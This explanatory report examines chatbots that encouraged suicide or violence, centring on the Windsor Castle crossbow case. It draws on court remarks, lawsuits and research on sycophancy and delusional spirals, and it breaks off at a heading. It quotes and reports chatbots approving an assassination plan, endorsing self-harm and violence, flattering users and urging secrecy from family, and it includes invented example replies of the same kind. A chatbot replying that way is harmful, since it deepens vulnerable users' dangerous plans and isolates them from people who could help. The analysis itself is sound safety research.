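# Chatbots that encouraged harmful acts, and the warning signs others saw beforehand

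## The cases, the observers and the kinds of evidence

Since 2021 some people have killed or injured themselves or others, or set out to, after long conversations with a chatbot that approved of what they had in mind, encouraged it or failed to oppose it. Most of the known cases come from the United States, with others in Britain, Belgium and Canada. Many have gone to court. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco alone on 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The legal dispute over blame raises the factual question of what relatives, doctors, employers, police and the companies themselves noticed beforehand.

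### The products and the cases

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. A chatbot uses a language model to write its side of a conversation. A companion chatbot is one offered as a friend, partner or fictional character. Replika is the clearest example. Its users create an artificial companion, talk with it and see a figure of it on the screen. On Chai and Character.AI, users build their own characters and talk to those that others have built. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, describes Character.AI's characters as largely user-made. The company entered bankruptcy in October 2026.

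ChatGPT is a general assistant for questions, schoolwork and writing, but people also use it for company. OpenAI has promoted it in similar terms, and PolitiFact quotes a company release that likened a newer version to "a helpful friend". Because ChatGPT has so many ordinary uses, others are less likely to notice when someone uses it for company. Someone who sees a companion app on a teenager's phone may wonder what he wants from it, but would probably assume that ChatGPT was there for homework. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, did begin using it for homework.

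The table gives the main cases. It includes two further products, Google's general assistant Gemini and Meta's chatbot character "Big sis Billie".

| Date | Product | Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Replika | Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen | Surrendered; nine years' custody, starting in a secure hospital |
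| March 2023 | Chai | A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide | His widow shared the chat logs with the press |
| February 2024 | Character.AI | Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide | His mother sued; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| March 2025 | Big sis Billie | Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, set out to meet the chatbot character in person | Fell on the way and died of his injuries |
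| April 2025 | ChatGPT | Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide | His parents sued OpenAI |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT | Shooting at Florida State University | Two people killed; one victim's widow sued OpenAI |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT | Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide | His family sued OpenAI |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother and then himself | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
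| October 2025 | Gemini | Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide | His father sued |
| February 2026 | ChatGPT | Mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia | Eight deaths; OpenAI changed its guidelines on notifying police |

### Precursors, warning signs, risk factors and leakage

Much of the vocabulary for what precedes violence comes from threat assessment, the work of judging whether a particular person poses a danger to a particular target. A *precursor* is a change in behaviour, a statement or a preparation that came before the act, whether or not anyone noticed it. A *warning sign* is a precursor that another person could observe at the time and that pointed to coming harm. A *risk factor* is a lasting condition, such as earlier illness or isolation, that raises the chance of harm without showing that it is near. *Leakage* is telling or hinting to someone else that one intends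 to do harm.

A hypothetical man who later attacks a neighbour has lived alone for years and has a history of depression. Those are risk factors, and they were as true five years before the attack as in the week it happened. In March he starts to lose sleep, which is a precursor but not a warning sign, because a colleague who sees him yawning has no reason to think of violence. In April he buys a weapon. The purchase remains a precursor if he locks the weapon in a cupboard where nobody can see it, but it is a warning sign if he leaves it in the hallway, where his sister passes it every Sunday, even if she never mentions it. In May he tells a friend what the weapon is for. That is leakage, and because the friend heard it, it is also a warning sign.

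Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, distinguish warning signs from risk factors in much the same way. They describe warning behaviours as acute, changeable and often accelerating, while risk factors are static and more distant from the act. They list eight warning behaviours, including leakage, planning or preparing an attack, a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, a burst of activity related to the target, and mounting desperation. Showing some of these behaviours does not mean that a person will become violent. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, looked for the eight behaviours in 257 adults who said they had threatened someone with violence, and found a fair number of them even in those who never went on to violence.

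Meloy and O'Toole wrote about attacks on other people, but half the cases in the table are suicides in which nobody else died. In this report, leakage therefore also includes telling someone about an intention to harm oneself.

The term "leakage" is harder to apply when a person types a plan into ChatGPT. Meloy and O'Toole accept diaries, blogs and emails as channels of leakage, but they limit the term to what professionals could discover before the act. It is unclear whether a chat log meets that condition, because it is private to the user but stored by a company. It is safer to treat a typed plan as only a precursor until a person reads it. The plan becomes leakage if, for example, the company's automated system flags the conversation as dangerous and an employee opens it.

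### Four questions inside the word "noticed"

After a death, people ask whether anyone noticed. The word covers at least four questions, and the answers often differ within a single case:

1. Was a change visible?
2. Did anyone know that a chatbot was involved?
3. Did anyone know what it said?
4. Did anyone act?

Sewell Setzer's case shows that a family can notice warning signs and act on them without knowing about the chatbot. By his mother's account, the family saw him withdraw and found him a tutor and a therapist, but she learned of his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot only after he died.

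Different observers see different kinds of evidence. The University of Minnesota's *Warning Behaviors/Indicators*, a guide that draws on FBI material, says that the people who know someone personally (friends, coworkers, classmates, family) are often best placed to see warning signs. They can notice that the person has lost weight, dropped hobbies or started keeping the bedroom door closed. The company that runs the chatbot has the full conversation but can't see the rest of the person's life. A clinician relies mostly on what the patient chooses to report, an employer sees conduct at work, and the police usually get involved only when one of the others calls them.

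Research on attacks that involved no chatbot gives some idea of what to expect on the first and last questions. Meloy and O'Toole cite a US Secret Service study of 37 school shootings. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. People with such knowledge did not reliably act on it, or prevent the attack when they did. In Finland in 2008, police interviewed Matti Saari about videos of himself at a shooting range and let him keep his legally held weapon. He killed ten people at his school the next day.

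The second and third questions are newer. In the older cases, the person had often told a friend, sibling or classmate about the plan, and any of them could have told someone else. When a user confides only in a chatbot, no such person knows the plan. Observers may then notice a change in the user but have no access to the chat, the only place where the user explained it.

### What the evidence is worth

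The best evidence on these questions is a finding by a judge who has heard witnesses, and of the cases in the table, only Chail's has one. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Hilliard (2023) weighs six days of evidence from three psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality, and explains why some opinions deserved more weight than others. But Chail pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the facts, and he did not give evidence. The judge also had to decide how far mental disorder reduced Chail's responsibility, not what his family could have noticed. Their observations reach the remarks largely through the psychiatrists' reports, so the remarks provide less evidence about the people around Chail than about his state of mind.

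Chat logs are the second kind of evidence. They preserve the exact words exchanged, so they do not depend on anyone's memory, but they cannot show how the user took a reply or what anyone else in the house saw. Excerpts can also mislead. Adam Raine's family has released parts of his conversations with ChatGPT. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI replied that these were "selective portions" that needed context, gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both sides may be right about the text, since the same transcripts could contain those referrals and everything the family quotes. Outsiders cannot judge how typical the worst passages were while the full transcripts remain sealed.

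A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, ranks lower as evidence. Lawyers write it to persuade, and it states one side's allegations before any court has tested them. A chat log quoted in a complaint is roughly as reliable as any other log, with the same worry about selection, but the rest of the account remains an allegation. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit that shows how weak an allegation can be. A North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, saying that the evidence was insufficient.

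No court has decided whether the allegations made by Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, are true, though they may well be. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed Garcia's suit to go forward in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The case ended before the later stages, where witnesses would have faced questions. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle to settle several families' suits, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after the agreement.

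Recollections given to the press rank last as evidence, because the speaker is not under oath and no opposing party challenges the account. They still vary in quality, sometimes within one interview. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. Anyone with the logs can check that count. The article also describes a painting Mathias made before he died, in which a black fence and chains enclose a swirl of colour, though nobody can verify what it meant to him.

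The evidence is uneven across the cases. Chail's case rests on judicial findings, which include extracts from his Replika conversations. The Belgian case rests on logs the widow shared and on her recollections. Wongbandue's rests on the chatbot's messages and what his family told reporters. For Setzer, Raine, Shamblin, Soelberg and Gavalas, the main source is a legal complaint, and several of these quote the logs at length. For the Florida State shooting, there are both logs and a complaint.

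The Tumbler Ridge case does not fit the ranking well. Outsiders know about the warning signs there mostly from press reports of a debate among OpenAI's staff and from the company's explanation of why it did not call the police. A company's account of its own conduct deserves about as much caution as a complaint, since both come from interested parties. It is more credible where the company admits something that damages it, as OpenAI did when it acknowledged banning the attacker's account months before the attack.

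### Hindsight

Nearly all of this evidence took shape after the outcome, so it is exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to believe that it was more predictable than it was. The bias affects memory as well as judgement. The invented man's colleague saw him yawn on perhaps forty mornings and thought nothing of it. After the attack, the colleague looks for an explanation and remembers the yawning, which now seems to have been ominous all along. The colleague doesn't think of the forty other tired people in the building, because nothing happened that would make anyone recall them.

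Even leakage can look plainer afterwards than it did at the time. Saari once told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting. She took it for a joke, as most people probably would. Studies of leakage have a similar problem. Meloy and O'Toole concede that these studies have no comparison groups, because they start with known attackers and look back for signs.

Grief can also bias accounts in either direction. A bereaved parent who needs the death to make sense may recall more warning signs than there were, while another may recall fewer because each one raises the thought that someone could have prevented the death.

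Litigation makes accounts more selective. A family suing a chatbot company has reason to say that the user's decline began with the first conversation and to say little about earlier trouble. It also has reason to describe a change noticeable enough to show harm, but not so obvious that the parents should have understood it. The company has the opposite incentive, and OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT. Even honest people will choose different facts under these pressures.

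The person who committed the act may also change the story. Chail wrote in his journal, "I will remove the parts of me lying", and the court accepted that he may have rewritten entries to suit a narrative. He later told doctors that he had made everything sound bigger than it was. But the order of events does not depend on his memory or motives. He ordered the crossbow on 9 November 2021, before he joined Replika on 2 December.

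Records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as a receipt, a school report, a call to the police or a message, are the best check on hindsight. They also help in assessing relatives' accounts. Garcia's statement that the family found her son a therapist is firmer evidence of what they noticed than any later description of his mood, because the family made the appointments while he was alive and appointments leave records.

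## What it means for a chatbot to encourage an act

A chatbot encourages a harmful act when it says something that makes the act more attractive, acceptable or feasible to the user. Such replies range from a detailed plan to a cheerful "okay".

### Five forms and one example

A chatbot can propose an act, approve the user's own proposal, supply the means to carry it out, discourage the user from telling others, or continue the conversation without objecting. Suppose a man who takes a daily drug for bipolar disorder writes to a chatbot that he will stop taking it on Friday and tell nobody. The table lists six replies the chatbot might give.

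| What the reply does | Reply |
|---|---|
| Proposes an act | "Why not drop the psychiatrist as well? You could cancel Tuesday's appointment." |
| Approves the user's proposal | "That's a brave decision. You know your own body better than any doctor does." |
| Supplies means | "Here is a message to the pharmacy that cancels your repeat prescription. You can send it as it is." |
| Discourages telling others | "Your sister would only panic. It's better if this stays between us." |
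| Carries on without objecting | "Okay! Back to your cover letter, then. Shall we fix the second paragraph?" |
| None of these | "Please talk to your doctor before you stop, because stopping suddenly can make you ill. What has been bothering you about the drug? Could you tell your sister what you're planning?" |

The man had already thought of stopping, so the chatbot can only propose a further step, such as leaving his psychiatrist. The reply about his sister doesn't mention the drug, but it may do the most to keep the plan hidden, since she is the person most likely to notice and object. Real conversations contain several of these forms of encouragement. Chail's Replika companion, Sarai, approved a plan he had brought to it, while a Character.AI chatbot allegedly brought up killing parents to J.F., a teenager who had complained about limits on his screen time.

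Carrying on without objecting may not count as encouragement, because the reply about the cover letter contains no support for the plan. But the man announced something serious and got an "okay". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. It therefore seems right to count a failure to object as encouragement when the user has stated the plan plainly, though as the weakest form. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on psychosis associated with chatbots, similarly distinguishes beliefs that a chatbot leaves unchallenged from those it actively reinforces.

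Whether a reply counts as encouragement can also depend on context. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) discuss a reply very close to the example, in which a chatbot told a user that, without a court order, he was legally free to stop his medication. They did not class this as facilitating self-harm, because stopping a drug isn't clearly harmful without further context. That is reasonable, since people often have good reasons to come off a drug. In the invented case, however, the man's illness and secrecy provide that context, so the same legal answer would amount to approval. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes the general point that each reply may look benign even when the whole conversation points to a worsening psychosis.

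### Why chatbots do it

A chatbot can encourage harmful acts without its developer intending it. Much of this tendency comes from training on human approval, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers take a language model and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like an answer because it agrees with them, so agreement raises the score whether or not the user is right. Over many rounds, the model can drift towards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with and flattering users even when they are wrong or at risk.

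This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. But users in a small trial liked it, and none of the tests before launch tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

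Training on approval does not always make bad replies more common. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. The study was led by researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad replies, such as a dubious claim for the chatbot to confirm, and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common bad replies were, even though that model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones.

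Role-play can also make a chatbot less likely to warn the user. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has written as a lover or a prophet for 200 messages, another reply in that voice fits the conversation better than a sudden plain warning. On a companion app, the user also wants the chatbot to stay in character.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, measured the pull of earlier replies in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. A delusion is a fixed false belief that the person keeps in the face of plain evidence against it. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed one. The researchers then estimated how far earlier delusional messages raised the odds of another. For a chatbot's message, their equation is:

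log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the user's delusional messages, z₂ is that of the chatbot's, and each β is a weight. Each delusional message adds to its sender's z, and its contribution fades with each turn. A matching equation covers the user's messages. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. The other influences (user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and user on the user's own later messages) each raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.5. The method shows that some messages predict others, but not that they cause them. The results fit what the researchers read in the logs, where some conversations began as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief.

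Memory can carry the same effect from one conversation to the next. If the man with bipolar disorder wrote in March that doctors never listen to him, the chatbot may treat that as fact in May. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

The safeguards meant to stop the worst replies can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Some people do talk that long. The longest conversation that Moore and colleagues collected had 5,067 messages.

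More recent systems do better on this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations, so memory can also make its replies more cautious. In OpenAI's tests of difficult long conversations, safe replies increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the danger emerged across several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, increased by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20 safe replies in a hundred to 30, or from 60 to 90. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that a related approach, adjusting replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages, substantially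 reduced the growth of delusional language.

### How often researchers find it

Moore and colleagues took the closest look at harmful conversations, working with the same group of 19 users. They recruited the users through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known. The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might do, had a language model apply them, and checked samples by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy.

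Two researchers also read every message that the language model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and thoughts of violence against others in 82. They then looked at the three messages that followed each one. After suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

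The exact figure for violence is unreliable. Elsewhere the paper puts encouragement of violence at 17%, possibly because the number was confused with the nearly identical figure for discouragement. More seriously, human checkers agreed with only three of ten sampled labels for facilitating violence and three of ten for facilitating self-harm. If the same error rate applied here, the true share for violence would be closer to one in ten than one in three. The labels may be more accurate when a user has just talked of killing someone.

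The codes also don't match the five forms. Those for facilitating harm combine suggestions, approval and means, and none covers silence. The closest code to discouraging the user from telling others covers messages in which the chatbot claims to understand or support the user as nobody else does.

The 19 users had all reported harm, so their logs can't be used to judge how chatbots usually respond to people. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Science*. They gave 11 models from the GPT-4o period 11,587 prompts and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or proposed. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster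 in 51% of them. For statements about harmful acts, including deception and self-harm, the average endorsement rate was 47%. These rates leave out replies that took no clear position, so they don't count cases where a chatbot encouraged an act by not objecting to it.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested whether a chatbot's approval changes people's minds. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, than those whose model disapproved. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a quarrel. People also rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted them more, which helps to explain why training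 on users' approval rewards such replies.

These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's verdict can influence a person's judgement after one short conversation. They had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. They also measured what people intended to do after a quarrel, which is very different from suicide or violence.

Sharma and colleagues examined real use on a far larger scale. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads a user towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. Claude models screened and rated 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, for example because a reply confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%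 there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it.

Those shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe distortion would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Claude rarely made things up outright. More often, it validated what the user already believed, and the user came back with a larger claim. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

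The Anthropic study provides little evidence about violence, because its screening removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. It also rated each conversation separately, so it could miss a plan that developed over several weeks. Still, its low rates are compatible with the logs of the 19 users, in which more than a quarter of the chatbots' messages endorsed delusions, because encouragement can be very rare across all conversations but frequent for a few people.

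### Agreement without intent

It makes more sense to judge a chatbot's encouragement by its effect than by its intent, since an approving reply supports the man's plan whatever produced it. A person who encourages a friend usually wants the friend to go ahead, but nobody has shown that a chatbot wants anything. If encouragement required intent, perhaps none of the replies in the table would count. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The source made no significant difference to how far sycophancy changed their judgements.

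A chatbot can do harm by agreeing with a user even when everything it says is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated user who is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. The chatbot gives only true facts but selects those that confirm what the user already suspects, and the user can still become highly confident of something false. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his drug for several weeks, and it accurately reports the side effects but never mentions what happens to people who stop taking the drug. Together, these answers would make stopping more attractive.

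The drawback of judging by effect is that someone in distress can read support into almost anything. If the man took a weather forecast as a sign that he should stop taking his drug, it would be absurd to say that the forecast encouraged him. It is fairer to ask what effect a sensible reader of the whole conversation would expect the reply to have. Intent may still matter a great deal to a court deciding who is to blame.

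### Encouraging and dissuading in the same conversation

The same chatbot may urge the man to see his doctor on Monday and draft his message to the pharmacy on Thursday. OpenAI raises the same problem when it argues in the Raine case that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. One could argue that a hundred referrals outweigh a few bad replies, and that it is inaccurate to say the chatbot "encouraged" him. The referrals may have lowered the risk for a time.

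The difficulty mostly disappears if "encourage" describes single replies rather than the whole conversation. The chatbot's reply on Monday dissuaded the man and its reply on Thursday encouraged him, and neither reply cancels the other. The order and content of the replies matter more than how many there were of each kind, since a message to the pharmacy, drafted for him just before the act, may influence him more than several earlier warnings.

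A single reply can postpone violence and also approve it. Moore and colleagues describe a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill those responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and said that if he still wanted to "burn" them after that, he should do it with her beside him. This reply counts as encouragement because it approved the violence, even though the delay might have helped.

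### The companies' reply

Chatbot companies respond that users steer these conversations, sometimes by breaking the rules. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and violated its terms of use.

Users seem to start many of the conversations that distort reality, and chatbots help keep them going. Sharma and colleagues found that users in such conversations most often sought validation and built on it. Mehta and colleagues estimated that a user's delusional message had about four and a half times the immediate influence of a chatbot's, but the user's influence faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's was stronger.

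The argument about terms of use concerns liability. A breach may help a company in court, but it doesn't change how a reply affected the person who read it. Many users also break no rule. The man with bipolar disorder only announced a plan, and the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI acknowledged happens as a conversation gets longer, even if the user hasn't misused anything.

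## A plan hidden from family: the Windsor Castle crossbow case

Jaswant Singh Chail had decided to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had bought a weapon before he first opened Replika. His chatbot "girlfriend", Sarai, therefore did not instigate the threat, contrary to what Pramod Thomas wrote when reporting on the sentencing hearing in September 2023. Sarai encouraged a plan that Chail had kept to himself for months while living at home, and he continued to hide it from his family until the last few minutes.

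### From the plan to the arrest

Chail had worked in a supermarket. His family is of Sikh heritage, and he was angry about the 1919 Amritsar massacre, when British troops opened fire on a crowd of thousands. He had visited the city with his family in 2018. He later told a psychiatrist that in early 2021 he decided to give his life a purpose by killing the Queen in revenge. He combined this plan with ideas about destroying old empires, partly drawn from *Star Wars*, and came to see himself as a Sith Lord, a villain in those films. The dates below come from the sentencing remarks of the judge, Hilliard.

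| Date (2021) | What Chail did | Who else could have known of it |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Applied to the Royal Marines, Royal Navy, Ministry of Defence Police and Army | Recruiters, who saw only the applications |
| September | Searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" | Nobody around him |
| Before November | Looked for a gun on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet | Nobody around him |
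| 9 November | Bought a crossbow online | The seller, and perhaps people at the workplace that received it |
| 2 December | Joined Replika | The company behind the app, if anyone there looked |
| 17 December | Told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | The same company |
| 21 December | Filmed himself at home in a metal mask, holding the crossbow | Nobody, as far as the remarks show |
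| 23 December | Took a train to Windsor | His family, who thought he was leaving for Marines training |
| 25 December, 01:52 | Tried to email his journal to his sister | Nobody, because the email did not reach her |
| 25 December, 08:06 | Sent the video to his sister and about thirty others | Everyone who opened it |
| 25 December, about 08:10 | Surrendered to a police officer in the castle's private grounds | |

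Chail's searches, purchases and applications left records, but the date of his decision depends on his own accounts, which vary. In his journal he traced the plan to his schooldays. He told one psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months, and another that he had formed the plan in early 2021. Hilliard accepted the early 2021 date and was sure that Chail, by the time he gave it, did not want to make the plan look older than it was. An older plan could only hurt him, since it put the decision before his illness. The early date is also supported by a journal entry about applying to the Grenadier Guards, a regiment that guards the royal palaces, in which he wrote "you can probably guess why". Even if he planned for only two months, he had started by late October, more than a month before he joined Replika.

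### What Sarai said

Chail and Sarai exchanged 5,280 messages, according to Guernsey Press' *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen exchanged sex talk* (2023). That works out at about 230 a day from 2 December to Christmas Eve. Many were sexually explicit, and the two exchanged such messages almost every night from 8 to 22 December.

The chatbot, Sarai, approved of Chail before he had named a target. On 5 December he wrote that he was an assassin. Sarai replied that it was impressed, and when he asked whether it still loved him, it answered "Absolutely I do", the Slough Observer reported from the prosecution's opening. On 17 December he said that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023) reports that he first swore Sarai to secrecy. The chatbot called the purpose "very wise". When he asked why, it answered that he was "very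 well trained", according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. In his journal, however, Chail described himself as a man of average fitness with no combat experience.

Sarai also told Chail he could do it "even if she's at Windsor", and when he asked whether he had to try, it answered "you have to". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. Chail told a psychiatrist that the figures he thought of as angels, including Sarai, had never told him to assassinate the Queen and had only encouraged him.

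Some of Sarai's replies also discouraged Chail. On 11 December he wrote that he would probably die in achieving his purpose. The chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai said it would never let that happen, but then agreed that they would be united in death. The chatbot objects to Chail's death in the extracts Hilliard sets out, but it never objects to the killing of the Queen.

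Chail gave Sarai's message of 11 December as his reason for stopping. In police interviews two months after his arrest, he said that while hiding in the grounds he had remembered being told that his purpose was to live, realised that he was not a killer, and walked out to a police officer. The judge accepted this. The message is in the chat log, but only Chail can say whether it stopped him. The officer had seen him and begun to approach, and soon had a Taser drawn. Chail denied that the Taser had changed his mind.

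If he was telling the truth, a single chatbot reply discouraging him from dying influenced him two weeks later, even though the chatbot had approved of the planned killing several times. The reply may have worked because it came from the companion he trusted most.

### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

The psychiatrists' dispute over psychosis mattered for the length of Chail's sentence and whether he would serve it in hospital or prison. Nigel Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, interviewed him for four hours. Christian Brown and Jonathan Hafferty had each been in charge of his care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and Hafferty gave evidence for the defence.

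Blackwood thought that Chail had not lost contact with reality. Chail had described four figures, three men and a woman, who kept him company and told him he was on the right path. He told Blackwood that he knew they were imaginary and could control them, which would make them pseudo-hallucinations, which the person recognises as unreal. Blackwood considered him a lonely, naive and angry young man who had mild to moderate depression at most, wanted notoriety and had planned carefully to get it. Chail had also apologised in advance, and Blackwood said that people in the grip of a very powerful psychosis do not seek to apologise (BBC, 2023).

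Brown and Hafferty both diagnosed psychosis. Brown pointed to Chail's sense of being on a mission, his identity as a Sith whose true face was made of metal, and his relationship with Sarai. In *Moment police stop crossbow attacker who claimed he was told to kill*, Booth (2023) reports Brown's evidence that Chail took the chatbot for "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai". When the judge asked how a psychotic man could have made such orderly preparations, Brown replied that psychotic people often keep some ability to function.

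Hafferty also thought Chail was more suicidal than murderous. He told the court that Chail expected a "heroic end", and he doubted that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen, according to the BBC's *Windsor Castle crossbow intruder wanted 'heroic end', court told*. Chail was sad when she died in 2022.

Much of the dispute was about what Chail believed he was talking to, and one exchange supports both sides. On 18 December he wrote that Sarai loved him only because of its programming. The chatbot answered that it was an AI, "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. According to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*, the prosecutor argued that Chail had known all along that Sarai was software and was testing what it could do. Hafferty replied that calling a chatbot an angel and expecting to join it after death was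 not rational behaviour. Blackwood's position seems to have softened. His written report said that Chail could still recognise that he was dealing with an AI, but when he testified he was neutral on whether Chail had realised it.

The experts were closer on the chatbot's influence. Brown thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Blackwood, who rejected the diagnosis of psychosis, still thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. The case for the chatbot's influence therefore does not depend on Chail having been psychotic.

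### What the judge decided

Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day. He could not say when the psychosis began, but thought September was the earliest possible time, and he was sure that Chail was not psychotic when he applied to the forces. Chail was therefore preoccupied with killing the Queen before he became mentally ill, and the illness attached itself to that idea rather than producing it.

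The judge agreed with Hafferty that Chail was deluded in believing he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot, Sarai. Chail had sometimes tested whether she was real, but he did not accept the results. His response to treatment also supported this finding. Sarai disappeared only after he started antipsychotic medication, and the prospect of losing her distressed him. If he had controlled her, as Blackwood believed, he could have summoned her whenever he liked.

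The judge also accepted that Chail was autistic, agreeing with Brown and Hafferty rather than Blackwood. He gave more weight to the doctors who had treated Chail over many months. The two Broadmoor doctors thought autism could make a psychotic episode more likely, and the judge treated this as the main reason Chail's autism was relevant.

The judge held that Chail's responsibility was significant despite his psychosis. For the offence under the Treason Act 1842, he started from the maximum of seven years and took off four months for Chail's age, remorse and clean record. He took off another 14 months for mental disorder and then a third for the guilty plea, which left 44 months. He added 16 months for carrying the weapon in public and 48 for threatening to kill, for a total of nine years, with a further five years on licence. Mental disorder reduced each of the three terms by only about a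 sixth before the later deductions.

The judge did not separately reduce the sentence for the chatbot's encouragement or estimate how much it had contributed. The nine-year term therefore reflects Chail's mental state and his preparations, and is little guide to how much blame Replika might deserve. Chail was to stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison.

### What his family noticed

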